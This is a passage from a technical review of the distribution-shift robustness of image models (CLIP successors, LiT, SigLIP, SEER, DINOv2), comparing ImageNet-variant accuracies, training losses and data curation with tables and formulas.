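| EVA-CLIP-8B | 7.5B, EVA | Merged-2B | 224 | 83.5 | 77.7 | 95.3 | 74.3 | 85.2 | 81.2 | +4.5 |
| EVA-CLIP-18B | 17.5B, EVA | Merged-2B and 43M more | 224 | 83.8 | 77.9 | 95.7 | 74.7 | 87.3 | 82.2 | +4.3 |
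| SigLIP-SO | 0.4B, none | WebLI | – | 82.0 | 76.1 | 95.1 | 74.0 | 71.9 | 70.6 | +4.8 |
| SigLIP-SO+ | 0.4B, none | WebLI | – | 83.0 | 77.2 | 95.8 | 74.5 | 82.5 | 77.0 | +4.6 |

Few of these models share their image-text data. OpenCLIP-G/14 and EVA-02-CLIP-E/14+ both used LAION-2B, a public web collection. EVA-01-CLIP-g/14+ and EVA-CLIP-8B both used Merged-2B, which combines 1.6 billion pairs from LAION-2B with 0.4 billion from another public set. The two SigLIP models both used WebLI, a private Google collection. Any other two rows differ in data, and usually in size or resolution too. Even the pairs with shared data are imperfectly matched when only one model starts from EVA weights, because those weights carry over some information from an earlier CLIP's training images.

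Most of CLIP's successors have effective robustness similar to CLIP's on ImageNet-V2. An ordinary model with CLIP's ImageNet accuracy would lose 12.0 points there, and CLIP avoids 49% of that loss. Measured the same way, ALIGN avoids 47%, BASIC 46% and the other successors 39 to 45%, except the public version of LiT, which avoids 25%. So larger models and datasets raised accuracy on both ImageNet and ImageNet-V2 without improving on CLIP's effective robustness. The successors' slightly lower shares don't necessarily mean their features are worse. The random-deletion estimate showed that a crude readout can inflate effective robustness, and a model that loses fewer answers to its readout would benefit less from this effect.

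ALIGN is the closest match to CLIP in accuracy. It matches CLIP on ImageNet-V2 and ObjectNet, scores 1.4 points lower on ImageNet-A, and scores 3 to 5 points higher on renditions and sketches. CLIP's robustness therefore doesn't depend on OpenAI's query list or on a vision transformer. ALIGN's higher scores on art could come from its larger and less selective dataset, though nobody has counted the drawings in it.

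A comparison within the EVA family shows that adding web data can make little difference. EVA-01-CLIP-g/14 and its "+" version have the same image encoder size and resolution and saw the same number of samples in training, but the "+" version used five times as many distinct image-text pairs, a larger text encoder and a larger batch. It scored 0.8 points higher on ImageNet, 3.0 higher on ObjectNet and at most 1.0 higher on the other variants. Its effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 was the same, which agrees with Fang and colleagues' finding about random subsets of a dataset.

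A model's average accuracy over the shifted test sets can match its ImageNet accuracy even if it does worse on some of them. Pham and colleagues plotted the average over the five variants against ImageNet accuracy and extrapolated that a zero-shot model with about 91% on ImageNet would have no gap between the two. Sun and colleagues report a gap of only 0.2 points for EVA-CLIP-18B, using an average that includes ImageNet. But ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A each cover only 200 classes, which makes them easier in one respect than the full ImageNet test. EVA-CLIP-18B scores 11.9 points higher on ImageNet-R than on ImageNet, which offsets losses of 5.9 points on ImageNet-V2 and 9.1 on ImageNet-Sketch.

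### LiT: adding text to a finished backbone

LiT is the most useful of these families for testing whether captions cause robustness, because it separates what the backbone learned from how the model produces its answers. Zhai and colleagues froze a ViT-g/14 trained to predict labels on 3 billion JFT images. They then trained a text encoder on 4 billion image-text pairs so that each caption's vector matched the backbone's vector for its image. They added no trainable layer on the image side in this version, so the image features were exactly those learned from JFT.

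LiT scored 85.2% on ImageNet and 82.5% on ObjectNet, compared with 76.2% and 72.3% for CLIP. This changes how we should interpret the JFT classifiers' deficit on ObjectNet, which could have meant that captions taught CLIP something JFT labels could not. ViT-e, a JFT backbone about four times as large as ViT-g, scored only 64.4% on ObjectNet with a class map, whereas LiT used a text encoder instead of the map and beat CLIP by 10 points. The map probably caused most of the deficit, although LiT also used larger images than ViT-e (288 pixels against 224).

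After fine-tuning on ImageNet, the same ViT-g/14 backbone scored 70.5% on ObjectNet, 12 points below the LiT version. A linear probe trained on ImageNet using the larger ViT-G/14 is 3.8 points more accurate than LiT on ImageNet, but LiT is ahead by 3.2 points on ImageNet-R, 3.0 on ImageNet-A and 12.9 on ObjectNet. The ObjectNet figures need some caution because papers don't always test in the same way. For example, Pham and colleagues list 18,574 ObjectNet images in their evaluation, while Sun and colleagues list 50,273. Still, LiT's advantage on three different shifts suggests that a JFT backbone contains robust features that an ImageNet classifier doesn't use.

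Pham and colleagues continued training BASIC on 1%, 10%, 20% or 50% of ImageNet's labelled images, keeping the contrastive loss and using the class names as captions. Accuracy rose on ImageNet but fell on every variant except ImageNet-V2, where it held steady or rose slightly. In the worst case, a gain of 3 points on ImageNet came with a loss of 8.3 on ImageNet-R. Because the model still used text prompts, replacing them with a linear classifier can't be the whole reason that fitting to ImageNet reduces robustness. Pham and colleagues present this as a correlation and don't claim that ImageNet itself is the cause. They also consider simple overfitting to a small dataset a poor explanation, because using more ImageNet images made the models less robust.

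#### Why a frozen backbone does better

Zhai and colleagues compared three ways of training on the same 4 billion image-text pairs, each with a small ViT-B/32 and about 900 million training samples. With a frozen JFT-pretrained backbone, the model reached 70.1% on ImageNet and 61.7% on ImageNet-V2. When the pretrained backbone was also trained, the scores were 57.2% and 50.2%. Training everything from scratch gave 50.6% and 43.3%.

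Freezing the backbone worsened the loss on the training pairs but improved it on captions from a different dataset. Zhai and colleagues also tested the backbones by fitting linear classifiers to a few labelled images, and found that contrastive training made unfrozen backbones less general. They concluded that these backbones were adapting to the particular pairs used for training.

These accuracy gains did not bring similar gains in effective robustness. Against the same baseline as before, effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 is 4.3 points for the frozen model, 5.7 for the unfrozen one and 4.8 for the one trained from scratch. JFT pretraining with freezing added nearly 20 points of ImageNet accuracy but no effective robustness on this shift. All three models were trained on the same image-text pairs, but not the same images, since the one trained from scratch never saw JFT. The comparison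 also covers only the mildest of the five shifts.

Updating the backbone need not be harmful. In BASIC's final stage, training both encoders a little further at a low learning rate raised ImageNet accuracy by 0.4 to 1.4 points. Another reason to update the backbone is that a text encoder cannot distinguish images whose differences the backbone never learned to represent. Pham and colleagues found that some models with frozen JFT backbones failed completely on handwritten digits, which are rare in JFT.

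#### What happens with a narrower backbone

The public version of LiT used a ViT-L/16 trained on the full ImageNet, which has many more classes than the standard benchmark, and a text encoder trained on about 25 million public image-text pairs. It reached 75.7% on ImageNet, close to CLIP's 76.2%, but scored 60.4% on ImageNet-R against CLIP's 88.9%, 37.8% on ImageNet-A against 77.2%, and 54.5% on ObjectNet against 72.3%. Its ImageNet score is also only loosely zero-shot, because the backbone was trained on labelled images from the same collection effort.

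This is strong evidence that a text interface and a contrastive loss are not enough for CLIP's robustness, since the public LiT has both. LiT is still more robust than a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet, which has the same ImageNet accuracy but scores lower on ImageNet-R (36.1%) and ObjectNet (26.5%). The two models differ in architecture, training data and readout, so we can't tell how much of LiT's advantage comes from text.

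The backbone's training images probably explain the difference between the public and private versions. JFT's images came from the web at large, while the full ImageNet was designed to collect clear photos of named objects. But the private version also had a larger backbone, larger images and about 160 times as many image-text pairs, so the comparison is not controlled. The missing experiment would pair both backbones, at the same size, with the same text data.

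#### Frozen backbones trained without labels

LiT can pair a text encoder with a backbone that learned from images alone. Zhai and colleagues tried this with DINO and MoCo-v3, an image-only contrastive method, and compared them with label-trained backbones. All the backbones were ViT-B/16 networks, and their text encoders were trained on the same 15 million image-text pairs from Flickr.

With text encoders attached, DINO scored 55.5% on ImageNet, MoCo-v3 55.4% and a backbone trained on labels from the full ImageNet 55.9%. DINO and MoCo-v3, which were trained on images alone, ranked the right caption for a photo first slightly more often, in 33.4% and 33.5% of cases, against 30.3% for the label-trained backbone. A backbone trained on ImageNet's usual 1,000 classes reached 64.3% on ImageNet but only 25.4% on caption matching, so its ImageNet score was a poor guide to its general quality. One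 trained on labelled scenes scored 28.5% on ImageNet and 25.1% on caption matching.

This comparison shows that image-only features can support zero-shot transfer about as well as label-trained features, but not whether they are equally robust, because Zhai and colleagues did not report its scores on the ImageNet variants. DINO and MoCo-v3 had also learned from ImageNet's own photos, without the labels, so testing the varied-images explanation would require an image-only backbone trained on the wider web.

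### EVA weights, size and resolution

CLIP's successors differ most on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet. DFN5B-CLIP-H/14 and EVA-CLIP-8B both score 83.5% on ImageNet with 224-pixel images, and they differ by only 0.3 points on ImageNet-V2. But EVA-CLIP-8B scores 13.5 points higher on ImageNet-A and 4.5 points higher on ObjectNet. Its image encoder is about 12 times as large, started from EVA weights, and was trained on different data. Any of these differences could explain the gaps.

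EVA-02-CLIP-E/14+ and OpenCLIP-G/14 both used LAION-2B and 224-pixel images, but the EVA model trained on fewer than a quarter as many samples. It was still 1.7 points better on ImageNet, about 2 points better on ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, 6.6 points better on ObjectNet and 12.8 points better on ImageNet-A. The image-text dataset can't explain these gains because both models used the same one. The main candidate explanations are initialisation and size, as the EVA image encoder is more than twice as large.

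A smaller EVA model suggests that size doesn't fully explain EVA's robustness. EVA-01-CLIP-g/14+ has roughly half as many image-encoder parameters as OpenCLIP-G/14 and was trained on mostly the same image-text pairs. It is 1.1 points less accurate on ImageNet, but 4.8 points more accurate on ImageNet-A and 2.3 points more accurate on ObjectNet. Starting from EVA weights therefore probably helps, but we don't know whether masked prediction itself is responsible. The model whose features EVA was trained to predict may have been trained on more useful images than LAION offers, and some of that advantage could have passed to EVA-01-CLIP-g/14+.

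Model size also seems to matter. EVA-CLIP-8B used the same pairs and resolution as EVA-01-CLIP-g/14+, but its image encoder was more than seven times as large. It scored 4.2 points higher on ImageNet, 5.9 higher on ObjectNet and 11.1 higher on ImageNet-A. Its effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 was almost the same, at 4.5 points compared with 4.6 for the smaller model. This resembles the result for the JFT-trained ViT-22B, whose extra size helped most on ObjectNet.

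Resolution has a similar pattern of effects. Sun and colleagues trained EVA-CLIP-8B a little further while raising its image size from 224 to 448 pixels. The model gained 3.5 points on ImageNet-A and 1.7 on ObjectNet, but at most 0.3 on ImageNet or any of the other variants. DFN5B-CLIP-H/14 gained 7.9 and 2.9 points on the same two tests when its resolution rose from 224 to 378 pixels, again with some extra training. SigLIP-SO+ is presumably a higher-resolution version of SigLIP-SO, because its advantage is also concentrated on these tests, at 10.6 points on ImageNet-A and 6.4 on ObjectNet. A plausible reason is that both sets contain many small or awkwardly placed objects, which are easier to recognize with more pixels. Differences this large can easily hide an effect of the training data or be mistaken for one.

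### The softmax and sigmoid losses

Most of these models use the softmax loss, the same kind that CLIP uses. A batch has N matching image-text pairs. The image encoder turns image i into a vector x_i, and the text encoder turns text j into a vector y_j, both scaled to length 1. The product x_i·y_j is then a similarity between −1 and 1. The softmax loss is

L_softmax = −(1/2N) Σ_i [ log( exp(t·x_i·y_i) / Σ_j exp(t·x_i·y_j) ) + log( exp(t·x_i·y_i) / Σ_j exp(t·x_j·y_i) ) ]

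where t is a learned number that controls how sharply the model distinguishes high from low similarities. The first term asks which of the N texts belongs to image i, and the second asks which of the N images belongs to text i.

Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, replaced this choice among N options with a separate yes-or-no question for each of the N² combinations:

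L_sigmoid = −(1/N) Σ_i Σ_j log( 1 / (1 + exp(−z_ij·(t·x_i·y_j + b))) )

Here z_ij is +1 if image i and text j belong together and −1 otherwise. The learned number b corrects for the rarity of true matches. Without it, a model that started with equal chances of "yes" and "no" would make huge corrections at first. Training starts with t = 10 and b = −10, which gives a pair with zero similarity about a 1 in 22,000 chance of being a match. The paper's printed formula has the opposite sign before b, but the version here follows the paper's pseudocode and agrees with *BiCLIP* (2026).

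The softmax loss depends only on the differences between similarities in a row or column, so adding the same amount to all of them doesn't change the loss. The sigmoid loss is computed separately for each pair, so it needs no totals across the batch, which saves memory. At test time, SigLIP applies the same scale t and bias b to every class, so, like CLIP, it predicts the class whose text is most similar to the image.

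Zhai and colleagues trained SigLIP and CLIP models on the same WebLI pairs, with the same moderate-sized encoders and 224-pixel images. SigLIP was more accurate on ImageNet with batches smaller than 32,000, and the difference shrank with larger batches. LiT's method with SigLIP's loss reached at most 84.7% on ImageNet, using the same image-text dataset and type of backbone as the original LiT, which reached 85.2% with a text encoder ten times as large. These experiments hold the data fixed but measure only ImageNet accuracy and caption matching, so they don't test whether the loss affects robustness.

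In the table, SigLIP's effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 is 4.6 to 4.8 points, close to that of softmax models with similar accuracy. This comparison doesn't show whether contrastive learning is necessary for robustness, since SigLIP's sigmoid loss and the softmax loss both reward a model for telling an image's own caption from other captions. By Xue and colleagues' argument, that task makes a model learn details beyond the object's category.

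BASIC includes a more relevant comparison of contrastive learning with label prediction. Pham and colleagues trained some models from scratch with the contrastive loss on ALIGN and JFT combined. For others, they trained the image encoder to predict JFT labels, then trained a text encoder on ALIGN's pairs. The two procedures gave almost the same ImageNet accuracy, whereas adding JFT to ALIGN improved contrastive models by more than 5 points. Pham and colleagues concluded that the dataset matters much more than the loss. The comparison isn't exact, because the label-trained image encoders never learned from ALIGN's images. It also covers only ImageNet accuracy.

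### SigLIP 2, Perception Encoder and a 2026 audit

*SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) adds captioning, self-distillation and masked prediction to the sigmoid loss, combining image-text learning with methods from image-only models. It reports better zero-shot classification than the original SigLIP at every model size. It also uses a more diverse mixture of training data, so the improvement can't be credited to the added losses alone.

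*Perception Encoder* (2025) presents a Meta model trained with a carefully tuned version of contrastive training and then refined on video data. The model averages 86.6% on a set of zero-shot ImageNet robustness tests, while BASIC averages 84.3% and EVA-CLIP-18B 83.6% on ImageNet and five variants. The averages may not cover the same tests, so the lead is approximate, but the result shows that a model can reach very high accuracy under shift with contrastive training, without the extra losses of SigLIP 2. The best features for many other tasks were in the network's middle layers, which suggests that scores based on the final output can understate what such a backbone has learned.

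*Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues, April 2026), an outside comparison, audited 22 models, including versions of CLIP and SigLIP 2. It tested classification on ordinary ImageNet photos, ImageNet-A, photos with misleading words on them, and computer-generated animal pictures. An algorithm had refined the prompts for the generated animals until a classifier often misclassified the pictures, producing scenes such as green dogs in clothes on a foggy day. CLIP scored 38.25% on these pictures. SigLIP 2 did better than CLIP in nearly all scenarios and also led in tests of outlining objects in images.

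The audit also included adversarially trained CLIP models, which scored 34.17% on ImageNet-A, below the standard CLIP models. This fits what Taori and colleagues found for ImageNet models.

The auditors suggest that SigLIP 2 may lead because its training data is more diverse or better targeted. The audit can't confirm this because it compares finished models without holding the data or the loss fixed. The audit also used only one of the five ImageNet variants, ImageNet-A, where scores depend unusually strongly on model size and image resolution.

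## Self-supervised models on uncurated and curated images

The image-only backbones in the LiT experiments were trained on ImageNet photos. If varied images explain CLIP's robustness, a backbone trained on images from the wider web should also be robust, even without captions or labels. Meta built two families of models that help test this. SEER was trained on random Instagram photos, and DINOv2 was trained mostly on web images that an automatic process selected because they resembled images in existing datasets.

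### SEER and a billion random photos

In *Vision Models Are More Robust And Fair When Pretrained On Uncurated Images*, Goyal, Duval and colleagues (2022) selected a billion public Instagram photos at random, without filtering or balancing them. They left out photos from the EU to comply with its data protection law. A sample of 10 million of the photos covered 192 countries.

The SEER models are RegNet convolutional networks with 40 million to 10 billion parameters. The largest was trained on each photo about once. Goyal and colleagues made it so large because they expected a smaller network to learn only the most common subjects. In earlier work, a network with a billion parameters had stopped improving after 32 million images.

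SEER's training method, SwAV, sorts images into groups that emerge during training:

1. The network turns two altered versions of an image, such as different crops, into feature vectors z_s and z_t.
2. SwAV compares each vector with 16,000 learned reference vectors c_k, called prototypes. Each prototype stands for one group.
3. It assigns each version to the prototypes that match it best, which gives the weights q_s and q_t. The Sinkhorn algorithm adjusts these weights so that all prototypes receive similar shares of the images, which prevents collapse.
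4. The network learns to predict each version's assignment from the other version's features.

The loss is

L = ℓ(z_t, q_s) + ℓ(z_s, q_t), where ℓ(z, q) = −Σ_k q_k · log( exp(z·c_k / τ) / Σ_j exp(z·c_j / τ) )

and τ, set to 0.1, controls how sharply the network distinguishes good matches from poor ones. Like DINO, SwAV uses no negative pairs.

Goyal and colleagues fine-tuned every model on ImageNet, then tested it on the shifted sets. The first four models in the table share one RegNet architecture with about 0.7 billion parameters. The last column uses the ImageNet-V2 baseline from Andreassen and colleagues.

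| Pretraining | ImageNet | V2 | R | Sketch | A | ObjectNet | Effective robustness on V2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet with labels | 82.1 | 71.3 | 41.0 | 27.7 | 21.6 | 44.1 | −0.1 |
| SwAV on ImageNet | 82.9 | 71.8 | 42.8 | 32.0 | 28.0 | 44.7 | −0.6 |
| SwAV on the full ImageNet | 83.9 | 73.3 | 47.8 | 37.9 | 37.8 | 50.0 | −0.5 |
| SEER | 84.5 | 74.7 | 51.0 | 40.2 | 43.6 | 54.3 | +0.1 |
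| SEER, 10 billion parameters | 85.8 | 76.2 | 56.1 | 45.6 | 52.7 | 60.2 | −0.1 |

Goyal and colleagues base the claim of greater robustness in their paper's title on comparisons with models pretrained on ImageNet. They didn't include CLIP or any classifier trained on JFT or hashtags, so their results can't show whether image-only training on web photos produces as much robustness as training with captions or labels.

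#### Objective and data

SEER differs from the label-trained network in both its training objective and its training images, but comparing both with the SwAV model trained on ImageNet shows the effect of each change separately. Changing only the objective added 6.4 points on ImageNet-A and 4.3 on ImageNet-Sketch, but less than 2 on the other sets. Replacing ImageNet with Instagram photos then added 15.6 points on ImageNet-A, 9.6 on ObjectNet, 8.2 each on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, and 2.9 on ImageNet-V2.

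The full ImageNet, which has about 14 million images, was enough for more than half of each of these data gains. A billion random photos were better than 14 million selected ones, but not by much for a set 70 times as large.

Other studies report mixed effects of the training objective on robustness. *CNS-Bench* (2025), which tests models on graded changes such as added snow or a cartoon style, reports that models pretrained with self-supervision and then fine-tuned were more robust than models trained with labels on the same images. On a subset of its images, accuracy fell by an average of 0.07 for a label-trained transformer and 0.05 for a masked autoencoder.

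In *Self-supervised Benchmark Lottery on ImageNet*, Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues (2025) fitted linear classifiers to ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 backbones from twelve image-only methods and found little robustness. None scored above 3.3% on ImageNet-A or 26.1% on ImageNet-Sketch, and all twelve fell slightly below the ImageNet-V2 baseline. DINO and SwAV ranked first and second on ImageNet but seventh and eighth on ImageNet-R. These results suggest that training without labels doesn't reliably make a model robust when it is trained only on ImageNet.

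#### How robust SEER is for its accuracy

SEER's scores are close to those expected from its ImageNet accuracy. Its effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 is about zero for both model sizes. On ImageNet-A, the 10-billion-parameter model scores 52.7%, compared with 49.6% for EfficientNet-L2, an ordinary ImageNet model with nearly the same accuracy. On ImageNet-R, SEER scores 56.1%, slightly below the 57.8% of the best model without extra data in Taori and colleagues' testbed.

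A much smaller model trained only on ImageNet's photos does at least as well on most of these tests. *Rejuvenating image-GPT as Strong Visual Representation Learners* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists results for a fine-tuned masked autoencoder with about a thirtieth of the large SEER's parameters. It scores 85.9% on ImageNet, 76.5% on ImageNet-V2, 61.0% on ImageNet-R, 45.6% on ImageNet-Sketch and 56.3% on ImageNet-A. It matches SEER on ImageNet-Sketch and beats it on the other four. ObjectNet, which is missing from that list, remains the best evidence that the Instagram photos helped, because SEER's score there rose by 9.6 points while its ImageNet accuracy rose by only 1.6.

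Instagram photos improved ImageNet accuracy more when models also learned from their hashtags. SWAG's hashtag-trained RegNetY 128GF has the same design as the smaller SEER in the table. After fine-tuning, it scored 80.4% on ImageNet-V2, compared with SEER's 74.7%. SWAG also learned from more than three times as many photos, so hashtags may not explain the whole difference. Its effective robustness after fine-tuning was only 0.7 points, which suggests that the hashtags mainly raised accuracy.

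SEER's accuracy on ImageNet-A improved steadily with size, from 19.6% for the smallest model to 52.7% for the largest. Goyal and colleagues suspected that SEER models might be better at handling an object's position and orientation, and tested this on simple black-and-white shapes. The smaller SEER identified orientation in 75.9% of cases and the label-trained RegNet in 75.8%. They concluded that the pretraining images were the more likely cause of SEER's better results. However, the shapes are quite different from photos, and Djolonga and colleagues found that more pretraining data made classifiers less sensitive to an object's position and rotation.

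#### A weakness that fine-tuning hides

With a linear probe, the smaller SEER scored 76.0% on ImageNet. The same network scored 78.4% when trained by SwAV on ImageNet and 80.6% when trained with labels. Even the 10-billion-parameter SEER reached only 79.8%. On Places205, a dataset of scenes, SEER had the best features of the four. It seems to have learned more from random Instagram photos about scenes than about the objects in ImageNet's classes.

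*Divide and Contrast* (Tian, Hénaff and van den Oord, 2021) had already found that image-only contrastive learning produced worse features from less curated collections. The paper suggested that such collections contain many rare subjects, so the images in a random negative pair are often too easy to tell apart for the network to learn much from them. SwAV has no negative pairs, but its equal-sized groups could cause a similar problem. If half the photos show people, about half the prototypes have to distinguish between pictures of people, which leaves fewer for everything else.

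### How Meta selected DINOv2's images

Oquab and colleagues blamed the poor quality of random web images for such results, and trained DINOv2 on a selected collection called LVD-142M. The selection used no captions, labels or other metadata. It worked as follows:

1. **Seeds.** The researchers chose existing datasets to show what kinds of images they wanted. These include the full ImageNet, the training photos of the 1,000-class ImageNet, Google Landmarks, street scenes, and 20 smaller datasets of things like aircraft, food, pets and museum objects.
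2. **Web pool.** They collected about 1.2 billion images from web pages, after discarding unsafe ones and exact or nearly exact duplicates. They also blurred identifiable faces.
3. **Duplicates.** A copy-detection network turned each image into a vector (an embedding), so that near-copies had similar vectors. The researchers kept one image from each group of near-copies, which left 1.1 billion. They then removed images that closely resembled those in their evaluation datasets, which left 744 million.
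4. **Embeddings for retrieval.** A second network, trained without labels on the full ImageNet, gave each image another vector. The similarity of two images s and r is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, f(s)·f(r) / (‖f(s)‖ ‖f(r)‖).
5. **Retrieval.** For large seed datasets, the researchers took the web images nearest to each seed image. They took 4 per image for the full ImageNet and Google Landmarks, and 32 for the 1,000-class ImageNet. For small seed datasets, they divided the pool into 100,000 clusters and sampled up to 10,000 images from each cluster that matched more than three seed images. They capped most of these datasets at a million retrieved images.

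The resulting collection leans heavily towards ImageNet.

| Part of LVD-142M | Images (millions) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The full ImageNet itself | 14.2 | 10.0% |
| Web images similar to the full ImageNet | 56.8 | 40.0% |
| Web images similar to the 1,000-class ImageNet | 41.0 | 28.8% |
| Landmarks and street scenes, original and retrieved | 9.3 | 6.6% |
| Web images similar to the 20 smaller datasets | 20.8 | 14.6% |

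Nearly four fifths of LVD-142M is therefore either ImageNet data or web images chosen for resembling it. DINOv2 learned without labels, but people chose which objects ImageNet should contain and checked its photos, and some of that human selection carried over to DINOv2's training data through retrieval. The network used to measure similarity had also learned only from ImageNet images, so it may have been better at matching photos to each other than at matching a drawing to a photo of the same object.

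Removing near-copies of test images from the training data gives DINOv2 an advantage over most web-trained models, because its scores on the shifted sets can't depend much on having seen the same images. It may well have seen others of the same kind, though.

### What selection adds

Oquab and colleagues tested whether selecting images helps by training a ViT-g, a transformer with 1.1 billion parameters, on four collections for the same number of steps. The uncurated collection was a random sample of 142 million images from the same web source. All scores in the table come from linear probes. The last two columns cover iNaturalist (animal and plant species) and Places205 (scenes), neither of which was a seed dataset.

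| Training images | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | iNaturalist 2018 | Places205 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full ImageNet | 85.9 | 73.5 | 81.1 | 67.0 |
| Full ImageNet without the usual 1,000 classes | 85.3 | 70.3 | 80.1 | 66.5 |
| Random web images | 83.3 | 59.4 | 68.0 | 67.2 |
| LVD-142M | 85.8 | 73.9 | 82.3 | 67.6 |

The model trained on random web images scored 2.5 points lower on ImageNet and 14.5 points lower on ImageNet-A than the model trained on LVD-142M. Its lower ImageNet accuracy may explain the entire ImageNet-A drop, without any loss of robustness, since Taori and colleagues' rough rule predicts a drop of about 20 points. The model was also especially weak at recognizing species, which may have contributed because some ImageNet-A photos come from iNaturalist.

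More surprisingly, pretraining on LVD-142M instead of the full ImageNet raised ImageNet-A accuracy by only 0.4 points, even though LVD-142M has ten times as many images, most of them from the web. A model can evidently reach over 70% on ImageNet-A without training on a broad sample of the web. Pretraining doesn't have to include the usual 1,000 classes either. A model pretrained without them still scored 70.3%, nearly 11 points above the one trained on random web images, although its linear probe was trained on ImageNet's labelled photos.

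These results favour training on selected images over random ones for recognising difficult photos. They don't show whether selection helps or hurts with drawings, because Oquab and colleagues report no ImageNet-R or ImageNet-Sketch scores for the four models.

Images can also be selected without comparing them to ImageNet. In *Automatic Data Curation for Self-Supervised Learning*, Vo, Khalidov and colleagues (2024) repeatedly clustered a large image collection and then sampled evenly from the clusters, so that common subjects no longer dominated. Models trained on the resulting dataset beat those trained on uncurated data, and matched or beat those trained on manually curated data. Some of the benefit of curation may therefore come just from balancing the subjects.

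### DINOv2 with a linear probe

The finished DINOv2 comes in four sizes. Oquab and colleagues compared them with OpenCLIP and with image-only models trained on ImageNet data, including iBOT, from which DINOv2 takes its masked task. All scores are from linear probes at 224 pixels, and the last column again uses the baseline from Andreassen and colleagues.

| Backbone | Training images | ImageNet | V2 | A | R | Sketch | Effective robustness on V2 |
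|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP ViT-G/14 | LAION-2B, with captions | 86.2 | 77.2 | 63.8 | 87.8 | 66.4 | +0.3 |
| MAE ViT-H/14 | ImageNet | 76.6 | 64.8 | 10.2 | 34.4 | 21.9 | +0.1 |
| iBOT ViT-L/16 | Full ImageNet | 82.3 | 72.4 | 41.5 | 51.0 | 38.5 | +0.7 |
| DINOv2 ViT-S/14 | LVD-142M | 81.1 | 70.9 | 33.5 | 53.7 | 41.2 | +0.8 |
| DINOv2 ViT-B/14 | LVD-142M | 84.5 | 75.1 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 50.6 | +0.5 |
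| DINOv2 ViT-L/14 | LVD-142M | 86.3 | 78.0 | 71.3 | 74.4 | 59.3 | +1.0 |
| DINOv2 ViT-g/14 | LVD-142M | 86.5 | 78.4 | 75.9 | 78.8 | 62.5 | +1.1 |

The largest DINOv2 and OpenCLIP models are almost equally accurate on ImageNet, so ImageNet accuracy explains little of the difference between their other scores. DINOv2 is 12.1 points better on ImageNet-A, while OpenCLIP is 9.0 points better on ImageNet-R and 3.9 points better on ImageNet-Sketch. On ImageNet-V2, DINOv2 has slightly more effective robustness, but the difference is less than a point, which is within the usual scatter. With the same readout, then, captions gave OpenCLIP a robustness advantage only on renditions and sketches.

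The larger images used in DINOv2's short final training stage can explain only a small part of its lead on ImageNet-A. Resolution can strongly affect ImageNet-A scores, but the ViT-g in the data ablation was trained without this stage and still scored 73.9%.

The linear probe puts OpenCLIP at a disadvantage. The same model scored between 3.5 and 5.5 points higher on ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch when used zero-shot. DINOv2 has no text encoder, so it has to be fitted to ImageNet. Comparing zero-shot OpenCLIP with the fitted DINOv2 widens OpenCLIP's lead on ImageNet-R from 9 points to 14 and reduces DINOv2's lead on ImageNet-A to under 7 points.

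### Photos and drawings

This pattern may arise because DINOv2's training images resemble ImageNet. ImageNet's 1,000 classes contain almost only photos, so web images chosen for their similarity to them are probably mostly photos too. ImageNet-A also consists of photos, and DINOv2 does best there relative to OpenCLIP. Mayilvahanan and colleagues' CLIP model trained only on photos does poorly on renditions, which makes this explanation plausible.

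Google's ViT-L/16, trained on JFT labels, scored 86.7% on ImageNet with a linear probe, close to the 86.3% of DINOv2's ViT-L/14. The JFT model was 3.3 points worse than DINOv2 on ImageNet-A but 15.5 points better on ImageNet-R. Both models were trained without captions, so the lack of captions alone can't explain DINOv2's deficit on renditions. JFT's broader selection of web images could explain it.

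But the labels themselves could also explain the deficit. If a photo and a cartoon of a dog both carry the label "dog", a classifier has to give them similar outputs. Captions have much the same effect. DINOv2 compares views of a single image, so its objective never directly trains it to match a photo of a dog with a cartoon of one. It could be trained on many drawings and still represent them somewhat apart from photos. Separating this explanation from the first requires training image-only and image-text models on the same images, as researchers later did with Web-DINO.

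The objection about drawings is also easy to overstate. DINOv2's ViT-g scored 78.8% on ImageNet-R, 21 points above the best model without extra data in Taori and colleagues' testbed. Its training data included some art, such as a million images chosen for their similarity to a museum collection. The deficit isn't a fixed limit of image-only training, since *DINOv3* (2025) reports gains over DINOv2 of about 10 points on ImageNet-R and 6 on ImageNet-Sketch.

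### Training recipe, size and distillation

Most of DINOv2's large lead over iBOT and MAE on ImageNet-A comes from its training recipe and larger network rather than its training images. iBOT's ViT-L scored 41.5% after training on the full ImageNet. A ViT-g trained on the same dataset with DINOv2's recipe scored 73.5%, 32 points higher, and switching to the selected web images of LVD-142M raised this only to 73.9%.

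The recipe combines many changes, including larger batches and more categories for the student and teacher to match. When Oquab and colleagues removed two parts of the loss one at a time, accuracy on ImageNet-A fell by 2.2 points without the term that spreads features apart and by 0.8 points without the masked task. Each drop is much smaller than the gap, and the researchers didn't measure how the recipe as a whole affected accuracy on drawings.

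The linear probe also exaggerates the weakness of the ImageNet-trained models. Ren and colleagues list results for MAE and iBOT after full fine-tuning. The fine-tuned MAE ViT-L reached 56.3% on ImageNet-A and 61.0% on ImageNet-R, while the larger ViT-H in the linear-probe table scored 10.2% and 34.4%. DINOv2's ViT-g still leads the fine-tuned MAE by about 20 points on ImageNet-A and 18 on ImageNet-R, compared with 66 and 44 points over the linear-probed ViT-H.

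#### Why the smaller models do so well

From ViT-S to ViT-g, DINOv2's accuracy increases by 5.4 points on ImageNet, 21.3 on ImageNet-Sketch, 25.1 on ImageNet-R and 42.4 on ImageNet-A. Most of this increase occurs between ViT-S and ViT-L, and the final step to ViT-g adds less than 5 points on any test. Effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 hardly changes with model size.

These figures don't isolate the effect of model size because only the ViT-g was trained from scratch. The three smaller models were distilled from it, meaning they were trained to reproduce its outputs. The ViT-g was kept fixed as the teacher, whereas DINO normally uses a running average of the student's weights.

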